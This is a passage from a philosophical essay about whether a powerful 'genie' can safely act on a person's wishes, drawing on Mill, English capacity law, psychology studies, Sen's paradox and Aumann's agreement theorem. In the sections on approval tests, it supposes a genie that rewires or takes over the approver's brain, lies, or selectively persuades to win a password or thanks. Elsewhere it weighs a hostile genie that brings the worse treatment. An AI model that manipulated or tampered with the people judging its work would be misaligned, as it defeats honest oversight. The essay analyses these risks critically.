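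The criticism still has force. Preferences can be good evidence of what people value or of what is good for them, just as the monk's choice is some evidence about the monk. But a researcher who never defines values may easily mistake this evidence for the values or interests themselves. An unchanging set of preferences would be especially unhelpful to Bykvist's philosopher, who will prefer Oxford or Sweden depending on which one they live in.

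### How English law decides for other people

Courts, doctors and carers have to decide what is in other people's best interests, even though philosophers disagree about what best interests are. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs this when an adult lacks the mental capacity to make a particular decision. Section 4 sets out how the decision-maker must determine the person's best interests, but doesn't define the term.

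The decision-maker must not rely merely on the person's age, appearance or condition. He must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and help the person take part in the decision as far as practicable. He must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. Where practicable and appropriate, he must take into account the views of carers and others interested in the person's welfare.

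Most of this list concerns the person's own attitudes, but none of them automatically takes priority. The Act therefore doesn't commit a judge to a desire theory or any other theory of well-being. By contrast, substituted judgement aims only at what the patient would have chosen, which relatives get wrong about a third of the time.

Under section 4, the decision-maker estimates the person's best interests rather than creating them. A doctor or carer complies if he follows the steps and reasonably believes that his decision is in the person's best interests. A reasonable belief can be false, so this standard makes sense only if he can be wrong about what those interests are. A judge's ruling has more authority because it settles what may lawfully happen, but an appeal court can still find that the judge was mistaken.

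In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man with a severe infection and a long-standing mental illness. He was likely to die soon without the operation, but he firmly refused it. The judge visited him in hospital, found that the man lacked the capacity to decide, and ruled that amputating against his wishes would not be in his best interests. The judge learned enough about the man to conclude that forcing the operation on him would be worse for him than leaving him alone, though the judge didn't know his total mind and could have been wrong.

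Some critics want the law to drop the best-interests test. In 2014 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that, where nobody can establish what an adult wants, the test should be the best interpretation of their will and preferences. That would bring the law closer to Morrison's view, but somebody else would still have to interpret what the person wants.

These powers do not apply to adults who can make the decision themselves, and the Act forbids treating people as incapable merely because they make an unwise decision. If a man with full capacity refuses an amputation, the surgeon must not perform it, even if the man is badly mistaken about what is good for him.

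## Whether a person's own choices are safe

English law lets the patient decide about the amputation because the decision is his, whether or not he decides well. Morrison's third step, that the only safe genie is yourself, is a stronger claim. People who find it convincing may be relying on any of three ideas: that people know their own good best, that they have the right to decide, or that their choices turn out well. Each can be true without the others. A doctor who smokes knows what smoking does to her and has every right to smoke, but it may still kill her at sixty.

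### Mill on who knows best and who decides

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of the first two claims. Mill argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can, and that nobody else, except people strongly attached to them, cares nearly as much how their life goes. A society that overrules someone for their own good has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for that person. Mill adds that fitting someone with a life is at least as hard as fitting them with shoes, which must be made to their measure or chosen from a whole warehouseful.

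Mill calls the individual "sovereign" over his own body and mind, and allows others to force him only to prevent harm to someone else. They may press advice on him even when he doesn't want it, but he is the final judge. Some of Mill's reasons don't depend on the person judging well. He argues that people develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, as muscles grow only with use. He grants that someone else might guide a man along a good path and away from harm, but asks what such a man would be worth as a human being. He also thinks that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself.

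These last two arguments hold even if people often choose badly, because a man learns from his mistakes and a life he has botched is still his own. The argument from knowledge is more fragile, but even many mistakes wouldn't refute it as long as anyone who overruled him would choose worse. It is very strong against a Victorian magistrate, but it may fail completely against a genie that could predict everything a man would do and feel, because such a genie could fit its choices to him.

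The same is true of what Mill considers the strongest argument, that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. He says a majority is as likely to be wrong as right on such questions, and often considers only its own tastes. This is an objection to majorities, and a genie that served one person might not share their ignorance or indifference.

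Mill also says that all the errors a person is likely to commit against advice are far outweighed by the evil of letting others force him to do what they think is good for him. That is plausible for errors like drinking too much or marrying the wrong person, but less obviously true if he has a powerful genie and one error could kill everyone in his street.

Mill does allow anyone to seize a man and turn him back if he is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, others may warn him but must let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The man with the Outcome Pump is like the man at the unsafe bridge. He doesn't want an explosion, so by Mill's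 reasoning a bystander who knew the Pump was about to cause one could knock it out of his hand.

### How well people know their own minds

Mill relied on observation and good sense for his claim about self-knowledge. Psychologists have since tested several parts of it, including people's ability to predict their own feelings, called affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference. But among people whose cases the university had already decided, those denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who got it.

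The two groups of professors were different people, which weakens the comparison. Studies like this also have a more general problem, which Linda Levine and colleagues described in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). They argued that people asked to predict how happy they will be after an event often predict how they will feel about the event instead. Later they report their mood in general, so the two answers don't match even if the prediction was good. When the researchers made the questions match, much of the error disappeared. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that other studies had asked matching questions and still found that people overestimate how strongly they will feel.

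Two later field studies suggest that both sides were partly right. Heather Lench and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, followed 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. People were fairly good at predicting how intensely they would feel about the result. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel that way and what their general mood would be, and they overestimated the effect on their mood more as time passed. Roughly, people can tell which result will hurt, but they don't expect to spend most of the following month thinking about other things.

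People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. The test was unfair in one respect, since there was no good reason to prefer any pair and the choice made no difference to what the shoppers would get.

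Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) avoided that problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at once on only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they generally explained why they preferred the face in their hand, sometimes citing features that the face they had chosen didn't have.

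Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* and got a similar result, with people missing about 80% of the swaps. But when an interviewer first helped them recall carefully how they had made a choice, they noticed 80% of the swaps. So people seem able to find the knowledge, or much of it, with help. This result is more favourable to Mill's view than the original experiment's, although few people have a trained interviewer to help them when they make a choice.

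Economists have mostly studied present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of American health clubs. People on a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. They lost an average of $600 over the course of their membership. Some may have bought the contract to force themselves to exercise, but if so, it didn't work very well.

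Researchers usually measure present bias with a number, β, by which a person multiplies every benefit or cost that isn't immediate. A β of 1 means no bias. The dieter who halved an eventual benefit of 5 and ate the cake had a β of 0.5. In *Working over Time*, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) estimated β at about 0.97 when people divided money between dates and about 0.90 when they divided tedious work. With a β of 0.90, the dieter would compare 4.5 with 3 and leave the cake alone. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) gathered 220 such estimates from 28 articles. They concluded that people are present-biased on average, that results vary a great deal between studies, and that researchers have been somewhat more likely to report the bias when they found it. These averages suggest that present bias mostly changes decisions that were already fairly close,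 though they don't describe everyone, and cake may be harder to resist than putting off tedious work in an experiment.

None of these studies directly tests whether people's important choices turn out well. Steven Levitt came closer in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website where people who were undecided about something, such as leaving a job or a partner, could toss a coin to decide, and users tossed it more than 20,000 times. They didn't have to follow the result, but those whose toss favored a change were more likely to make it. On important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those whose toss favored carrying on. Levitt infers that people may be too cautious about big changes. The participants were volunteers who were already undecided, many never answered the later questions, and happiness was self-reported. Still, if undecided people had been choosing as well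 as possible, a coin toss shouldn't have improved their choices.

Together, the studies are strong evidence against the idea that you are a faultless genie for yourself, but much weaker evidence against the idea that you are one who avoids disaster. Most of the errors are about how long a disappointment will last, which face you picked, or how often you will use the gym, and you can make all of them without coming close to disaster.

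### Why ordinary choices are mostly survivable

A defender of Morrison can add that people manage their own lives tolerably well despite their mistakes, partly because one person's power is small. Someone who badly misjudges a career loses a few years and some money. Mistakes also tend to show up early. A bad job is usually unpleasant within a few weeks, and the person can then leave. Even the gym members eventually cancelled, though on average more than two months after their last visit.

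A person's safety can depend heavily on being able to reverse his choices, as some invented figures show. Suppose he makes a hundred important choices in a lifetime, and each has a 1% chance of being a mistake that would ruin him if he stuck to it. If he notices and reverses nine in ten of these mistakes, the risk per choice falls to 0.1%, and his chance of getting through all hundred unruined is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If his judgement is the same but he can't reverse any of them, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

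Mill makes a related point about slavery. He treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable" to him, and his staying with it when he could leave as further evidence. A man who sells himself as a slave gives up every later choice, so his remaining a slave is not evidence that it suits him. Mill therefore thinks the law is right to treat such a contract as void. He says the same reasons apply much more widely, although the needs of ordinary life limit them.

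A genie takes away most of this protection. If it carries out every wish completely and at once, the wisher has no time to discover a mistake before the wish is fulfilled. The outcome may also be too large to escape. Someone who likes quiet might move to the country, find it dull, and return to town by spring. If he wished for quiet and a powerful genie emptied the town, his taste and judgement would be no worse, but he would have nowhere to return to. If he was the first to make such a wish, he also couldn't have learned from other people's mistakes, as someone choosing a career can.

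A genie also magnifies the wisher's power to repair things. If his first wish ruins the kitchen, he can use the second to put it right. A second wish doesn't help if he is under a flaming beam, and it may not help if the first has changed what he wants, because he will then see nothing to repair.

The old defence of a person's own choices was about people with ordinary strength, so it can't simply carry over to a person with a genie. We now have to judge the pair, which a commenter named Peter de Blanc described as you plus an unsafe genie. A genie that worked slowly, or that the wisher could stop halfway, would restore some of the protection that ordinary strength provides.

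### Making the wisher's later approval the test

If people are poor at predicting what they will like, it seems sensible to let them judge the outcome once they have it. Two suggestions under Yudkowsky's post rely on this: Stanislav Datskovskiy's password for a satisfied user and David C's uncoerced thank-you. They are appealing because a genie's safety depends on how the wisher regards its work afterwards, and both make the genie aim for his approval.

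A random password of twenty letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so falling debris will practically never type it by accident. But a correct password shows only that somebody who knew it typed it. Qiaochu Yuan replied that the genie could rewire the person who approves, or take him over. This is the main worry with a clever genie, because making his brain feel satisfied may be an easier way to get the password than honestly satisfying him.

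Even the mindless Outcome Pump can get a person's approval for a bad outcome without altering their brain. Suppose that without the device, the mother has a one in a thousand chance of an ordinary rescue. Suppose also that there is a one in a hundred chance that a firefighter confuses her with another woman and tells the son she is safe, and that he then types the password. The Pump resets until somebody enters the password, which raises the probability of both outcomes by the same factor. The false report therefore remains ten times as likely as the real rescue, and the mother survives in only about one in eleven of the outcomes the son approves.

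The wisher could delay his verdict until he has had time to find out the truth. That would deal with the firefighter, but people adapt to what happens to them, so their later contentment is a weak test of whether they got what they wished for. Gilbert's professors had all wanted tenure, yet some years later those who had won it and those who had lost it were about equally happy. A genie judged by their satisfaction at that point would have had little reason to care which outcome it brought about.

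An early verdict could be unreliable, as the photograph trick shows. Most people accepted a face they hadn't chosen and sincerely explained why they liked it. A genie that quietly swapped one outcome for another of the same general kind might well be thanked, without altering anyone's brain. Presumably more people would notice the swap if it involved someone they knew well, such as their mother.

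David C's condition about coercion is meant to rule out the worst of these methods, but as Nick Tarleton replied, coercion is as hard to define as the original wish. If it covers only force and threats, the genie may lie. Even if lies are also banned, the genie may choose which truths to tell, and in what order, until the wisher agrees. A ban on all influence would also forbid the genie to explain what it had done, so the wisher couldn't give an informed verdict.

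People tell persuasion from coercion every day, usually without a definition. Mill relied on the difference, since he wanted people to influence one another by argument and encouragement instead of by "whips and scourges". But he was unsure when the persuader had something to gain. He thought people must be free to gamble, and generally free to advise one another to do whatever they are free to do. He found considerable force in the arguments against letting someone make a living from encouraging gambling by keeping a gambling-house, but he wouldn't decide the question. Like the gambling-house keeper, a genie whose task is to obtain the wisher's thanks has something to gain from the wisher's answer, and it may be far more persuasive.

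Approval is still useful evidence. If a friend cooks you dinner and you enjoy it, your thanks are good evidence that the dinner was good, because the friend was trying to cook well and had few other ways to get your thanks. Thanks become weaker evidence when they are the goal and there are more ways to get them. A wisher could sensibly use his own later verdict to check a genie that was aiming at something else, such as the mother's safety. Datskovskiy and David C make that verdict the genie's goal, which requires it to be much more reliable than a person's approval can be.

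### Hayek and the knowledge nobody has in one place

In the fifth step, Morrison moves from one person to everybody and lets people's individual choices define the public's interests.

The best argument for something like this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), and it doesn't require anyone's mind to be unknowable. Hayek was arguing against central planning. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular circumstances. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. No planner has all of this knowledge, and it goes out of date while someone is collecting it. The people who have it can use it only if they make the decisions themselves or take an active part in making them.

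Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people who use tin start to save it or use something else. Very few of them need to know why the price rose, and nobody has to work out how the whole world should share the remaining tin.

This is a much better basis for the fifth step than Morrison's own. It requires only that no single office knows what millions of people know between them, which was plainly true in 1945. But it concerns what planners can find out in practice, so a genie that knew what everyone would do might be an exception. A follower of Hayek could reply that much of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody with a living to earn is on the spot, looking at the half-empty ship. That makes the genie's task harder but doesn't show that it is impossible.

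The argument also applies better to tin than to people's interests. A price reflects what buyers are willing *and able* to pay. If a rich man bids more for water for his lawn than a poor man can bid for water to drink, the price correctly reflects the bids but doesn't show whose interest in the water is greater. Local knowledge has gaps too. The merchants who revived their shopping street knew it better than any official could, but they didn't foresee what their landlords would do.

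### Other people, and people who cannot choose

The public's interests are also more than the sum of private ones, because people's choices affect one another. A factory owner and his customers may all be happy with a deal that poisons the river for a village downstream. The villagers' own choices didn't cause the poisoning, so those choices can't show that it is good for them.

Mill's principle protects only conduct that concerns the person himself, so it gives libertarians less support here than they sometimes assume. Mill says that trade is a social act and that society may in principle regulate it, for example to prevent the adulteration of goods or protect people in dangerous jobs. He favoured free trade because he thought it gave people cheaper and better goods, and he says this argument is different from the one for individual liberty. But he doesn't think every loss to others justifies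 interference. For example, candidates who lose out in a competitive examination have no right to be spared the disappointment.

Mill wanted to protect choices that concern only the person making them, and a genie would leave its owner with fewer of these. When a man who likes quiet can only close his window, his taste affects nobody else, but a genie that could empty the town would make it the concern of everyone who lives there. Since Mill lets society intervene wherever there is a definite risk of damage to others, his principle would probably allow more control over the owner of a powerful genie than over anyone else.

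*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a 1970 paper by the Indian economist Amartya Sen, identifies a difficulty that arises even when a person's choice affects others only in that they mind it. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for obscenity. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
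|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is filth, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would be even more pleased if Prude had to.

Suppose each man may decide for himself whether he reads a book. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Respecting both men's freedom therefore puts "Lewd" at the top and "Prude" at the bottom. But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". If society also follows any preference that everyone shares (the Pareto principle), "Prude" must rank above "Lewd", which makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no method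 of ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each without sometimes producing such a cycle.

The paradox applies to the fifth step. When each man decides what he himself reads, Lewd reads the book, though both men would prefer another available outcome. If the public's interests are whatever its members' chosen actions produce, then this result is in the public interest, even though both members of this public would vote against it.

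The economist Pedro Schwartz gives a classical liberal's reply to Sen in *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*. He objects that Sen's society has no property, contracts or markets, which real societies use to settle such quarrels. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, he can sell it to Prude, who will lock it away unread. If reading it is worth £20 to Lewd and keeping it from him is worth £50 to Prude, any price in between leaves both better off, and neither is forced to trade.

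This is a good reply whenever the two can agree on a price, though it avoids the circle by adding money to the problem. If Prude can raise only £10, the sale falls through. They could still agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. But Prude would then be tempted not to read it, since he would most prefer that nobody did, and the only way to enforce the agreement would be to watch him read. A liberal would hardly want a court to order that. In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Sen looked for a solution instead in people developing values that respect one another's privacy and personal choices. The paradox would not arise if neither man minded what the other read.

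Some people can't take part in any of this. About a quarter of the people in the world are under fifteen. Others have advanced dementia or are unconscious, and nobody can learn what is good for a baby from the actions it chooses. Mill says that people who still need others to take care of them must be protected against their own actions. This is hard to deny, so somebody has to form a view of another person's best interests, as English judges regularly do.

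The exception is also easy to abuse, and Mill abused it himself in the same passage of *On Liberty*. He extended it to whole societies that he thought backward, and called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India. A libertarian could fairly say that if even Mill could classify millions of adults as children, we shouldn't have much confidence in anyone who decides which people the exception covers.

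### Whether libertarianism follows

It doesn't follow from Morrison's steps that a person's own choices are safe. He gave up most of the first step when he accepted Roko's genie, and the fourth depends on a disputed theory of well-being. The fifth fails for babies and for the village by the river. Even if all the steps were true, Morrison would still lack a principle linking what people can know to what they may do to one another. Nobody could show that leaving people alone served the public's interests if those interests couldn't be defined.

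Complete ignorance of what is good for people would be a problem even for a libertarian state. Its courts and police would still have to protect people from injury, theft and fraud, so it would have to decide what counts as an injury and who owns what. Mill describes the basic duty as not injuring certain interests of other people that ought to count as rights. Deciding which interests those are requires at least a rough idea of what is good for people in general.

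The best reply for defenders of individual choice is to argue from how power works instead of claiming that nobody can know another person's interests. An official who decides for a million people usually knows less about each of them than they know about themselves, and cares less. One person's mistake harms one household and the neighbours learn from it, whereas an official's mistake affects everyone at once and may take an election to reverse. Ordinary choices are fairly safe because the chooser has little power, discovers mistakes early and can change course, and governments are worse placed on all three counts. The psychologists' findings don't undermine this argument, since officials are people too and presumably make the same errors.

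It supports a strong presumption that adults should run their own lives, which many people who are not libertarians also accept. But a presumption can give way, and whether it should for schools, clean rivers or safe factories depends on the facts of each case. The reply is an argument against putting great power behind one person's judgement, so it also counts against Morrison's genie and is a reason for caution even when the judgement is your own.

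## A genie that shares the wisher's priors and beliefs

On 25 and 26 November 2007, three of Yudkowsky's readers discussed a genie that would reason as the wisher does. Kevin recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had shown that two Bayesians with the same priors can't disagree. A Bayesian starts with a set of probabilities, called a prior, and revises them by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in. Kevin suggested wishing for a genie "that perfectly shares my goals and prior probabilities". Recovering_irrationalist preferred a genie whose priors matched reality to an omnipotent copy as ignorant as the wisher. Peter de Blanc agreed, and thought it silly to wish for a genie with your own beliefs because you and an unsafe genie together already make one.

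Kevin asked for shared priors, but de Blanc was talking about shared beliefs, and a genie can have either without the other. We assume for now that the genie has the wisher's goals, so that the question is only about knowledge.

### What Aumann proved

The theorem Kevin remembered is Aumann's, not Hanson's. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability a person assigns to the event after seeing their evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

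Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people first think every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has had, they learn less from each other's figures, because 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads and a tail. They then have to keep exchanging revised figures, and the theorem implies that the figures will eventually match.

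To prove this, suppose the posteriors are common knowledge. Then there is a set of possibilities *P* that both people publicly know to contain the truth. The first person's evidence divides *P* into smaller sets, and her posterior must be the same number, *q*₁, in all of them, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given *P* is a weighted average of her posteriors in these sets, so it is also *q*₁. The same reasoning about the second person gives *q*₂. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given *P*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

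Kevin's summary leaves out the condition of common knowledge, and the claim is false without it. Aumann's counterexample can be told with cards. Somebody draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, and the question is whether it is A or D. The wisher learns whether the card is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. The genie learns only whether it is D. Suppose the card is A. The wisher knows it is A or B and says 1/2, while the genie knows it isn't D and says 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But as far as the genie knows, the card might be C, and then the wisher wouldn't know the genie's figure, so the two figures aren't common knowledge.

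If the two speak, they soon agree. The genie announces 1/3, which publicly rules out D. If the card were C, the wisher would now answer 0. He answers 1/2, so the genie learns that the card is A or B and also moves to 1/2.

Hanson had been more careful than Kevin. In a paper quoted by Econlib (2015), he and Tyler Cowen wrote that people who meet both conditions cannot *knowingly* disagree. If a genie has seen a building's plans and the wisher hasn't, they may have identical priors but opposite opinions about which staircase is safe. Talking helps only if they believe each other. Aumann says that people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other", but a wisher who obtained his genie from an unsafe one has no obvious grounds to trust it.

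Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds four more assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that both people commonly know which prior they share and that each updates on it correctly. Weakening any of the four allows cases in which people share a prior, commonly know each other's probabilities, and still disagree. So a genie and a wisher could have exactly the same priors and still disagree because the wisher wasn't sure their priors matched.

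Kevin didn't really need the theorem, though. A good reason to want a genie with the wisher's goals and priors is that it will choose what the wisher would choose if he had its evidence, even if they never compare opinions or agree beforehand.

### Where priors come from

Aumann assumes that people share a prior. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational people ought to. He starts from the fact that a person's prior has a cause, such as genes or upbringing. If you learned that you were convinced fleas sing because an experimenter had adjusted your brain, you might well think it irrational to keep that belief.

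To reason about such causes, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier stage, before they know which priors they and everyone else will get. Their beliefs at that stage are a *pre-prior*, *q*. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that for every event *E*,

*q*ᵢ(*E* | *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

In words, your prior for an event should be what your pre-prior would give it once you learned who had been handed which prior.

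Hanson's condition is stricter than it looks. He discusses a possible gene for optimism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance gives this gene to one of two siblings. Whoever has it starts out 80% sure that a new medicine works, and the other starts out 30% sure. The brother gets the gene. By Hanson's condition, his pre-prior must have given the medicine an 80% chance of working if he got the gene and a 30% chance if his sister did. But then which sibling got the gene would be evidence about the medicine, and nothing in the ordinary rules of inheritance connects the two. If the siblings accept those rules, neither can keep their starting probability just because they were born with it.

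Anyone who keeps an unusual prior has to believe, as Hanson put it twelve years later in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that "my prior had special origins". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point in *The Complexity of Agreement*. He asks how you can justify favouring your own prior when, for all you know, somebody switched it with another person's at birth.

The weak point is Hanson's pre-rationality condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds the argument interesting but "not clearly right". In a discussion under *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson’s Pre-Rationality*, Hanson agreed that his definition excludes anyone who reasonably thinks that a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs. That belief sounds very sensible for an AI, but Hanson's condition would require the AI to think that if a crazy programmer had given it crazy beliefs, the world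 would probably have been crazy to match. He replied that he only wanted to stop non-crazy people from excusing their disagreements by claiming different priors.

The argument shows that a difference in priors is a bad reason for a wisher to distrust a genie, but it doesn't give him a reason to adopt the genie's priors. He would have one if he knew that the genie's maker had tested those priors against the world, because they would then have a special origin.

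Agents that share a prior can also reach agreement much faster. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calls common priors a very strong assumption for people and AIs, and an unlikely one even for two humans, so he works out what happens without it. Aaronson had earlier shown that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ after about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how many states the world could be in. Without a common prior, Nayebi's guarantee for a single task is about *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where *D* is the number of possible states. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 messages with a common prior and 10,000 plus *D* without one (ignoring constants). *D* is more than a billion for a task that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts.

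### The same priors are not the same beliefs

A prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, according to a summary of a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, reposted by Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects*. A person's present beliefs come from only the part of the prior that matches what they have seen so far. A genie with the same prior and more evidence believes what the wisher would believe on that evidence, so it needn't share the wisher's ignorance.

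Suppose a man has a fatal illness and a choice of two treatments. He thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of curing him and treatment B has a 30% chance. The true chances are 10% and 90%. He hasn't heard of a trial in which A cured 10 of 100 patients and B cured 90 of 100.

How far the trial should move him depends on how firmly he holds his opinion. One can measure that firmness as a number of imagined earlier patients. If the number is ten, he treats A as if he had already seen it cure eight people out of ten, so after the trial his estimate for A becomes (8 + 10)/(10 + 100), or about 16%. If the number is a thousand, his estimate becomes (800 + 10)/(1,000 + 100), or about 74%.

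| What the genie has | Its estimate for A | Its estimate for B | What it chooses | His real chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His present beliefs | 80% | 30% | A | 10% |
| His priors, worth 10 patients, and the trial | 16% | 85% | B | 90% |
| His priors, worth 1,000 patients, and the trial | 74% | 35% | A | 10% |

The first genie repeats his mistake. The second corrects it, and would do so as long as his opinion carried less weight than data from 160 patients. The third has read the trial but still gives him the wrong treatment, because he would have chosen it too after reading the trial. Changing this genie's choice would have taken a trial with more than 625 patients for each treatment. He would have agreed with the genie at every stage, so he could die without ever thinking that it had chosen badly.

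Recovering_irrationalist's objection therefore applies fully to the first genie and not at all to the second. It applies in a different form to the third, which has plenty of evidence but can't learn from it. A wisher who suspects he is stubborn might prefer a genie with better priors than his own.

The wisher shouldn't give up his priors too easily, though. Beth Barnes, writing about work with Paul Christiano in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a program that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs perfectly, and so does "a husky is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half". A neural network may well learn the second rule, and will then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd before seeing any photographs.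 The human prior is much better here, and a genie without it could learn something ridiculous from the same evidence the wisher saw.

Kevin's wish is also less definite than it sounds, because it's unclear which of a person's beliefs count as his prior. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, complains that the literature hardly discusses how past experience forms them. When a reader of Hanson's blog asked whether an impression of a passing car could count as a prior, the answer was that priors don't come from experience. On that strict view, the sick man's prior is whatever he believed before he learned anything, and nobody could say what that was. If the genie starts from his present opinions instead, it must not update them on evidence he has already used. Suppose his 80% came from ten acquaintances who took treatment A, eight of whom recovered. If the genie counts those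 ten people again, its estimate stays at 80%, but it takes twice as much new evidence to shift it by the same amount.

### You and an unsafe genie

De Blanc's objection was a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this.

1. You and an unsafe genie together form a system that turns wishes into outcomes, which makes the pair a genie.
2. The pair has your beliefs.
3. So if you have an unsafe genie, you already have a genie with your beliefs.
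4. The pair isn't safe.
5. So there is no point in wishing for a genie with your beliefs.

The second step is true of some wishes. If the sick man asks for treatment A because he wrongly believes it is best, and the genie obeys, he gets the same treatment a genie with his beliefs would have chosen, and he has a 10% chance of living.

It is false when the genie chooses the means. The man outside the burning building believed that an explosion would kill his mother, and he didn't want her killed. The Outcome Pump blew up the building anyway, because it didn't use his beliefs to choose the means. A genie that acted on his beliefs and goals would have expected the explosion to kill her and ruled it out. De Blanc is right that wishing for such a genie does nothing about ignorance, but wrong to call the wish silly in general, since the man would have gained a great deal by swapping the Pump for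 one.

That weakens Morrison's claim that the only safe genie is yourself. A copy of the sick man with unlimited power and all his beliefs and values would give him treatment A. It would avoid the disasters he can foresee but not the ones he can't, which are the kind people's mistakes in their own choices usually cause. The genie that has his priors and knows about the trial believes things he doesn't, so it doesn't have his mind, yet it is much safer for him. Morrison could reply that this genie is still "yourself", only better informed. But that would make "yourself" an imaginary adviser like the one in full-information accounts of a person's good, and Morrison's claim was about the person who actually exists.

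### Trusting a genie that knows more

If the sick man expects treatment A and the genie brings him treatment B, he can't tell whether the genie knows better than he does or wants him dead.

A simple case shows how much he should worry. If his opinion is worth ten patients, he is about 99% sure that A is the better treatment. Suppose a good genie always brings the better treatment and a hostile one always brings the worse, and that he was 95% sure his genie was good. Before the genie brought anything, he put the probability that it was good and would bring B at 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, and the probability that it was hostile and would bring B at 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495. Once B arrives, the chance that the genie is good falls to 0.0095/0.059, or about 16%, so he should refuse B, even though it would probably have saved him. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to accept B only if he was more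 sure that the genie was good than that A was better, which here means more than 99% sure.

The simplest remedy is for the genie to show him the trial. If he believes the figures, he will move to 16% and 85% by himself and ask for B. He has to trust the genie's honesty about one document, which he can perhaps check with a hospital, but not its judgement. This works because he and the genie share priors. In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he often disagrees with people who know more than he does, and asks them what *he* would conclude if he had read everything they have. An ordinary expert can only guess, because her conclusions depend on her own priors as well as her reading. A genie with Caplan's priors could answer him exactly.

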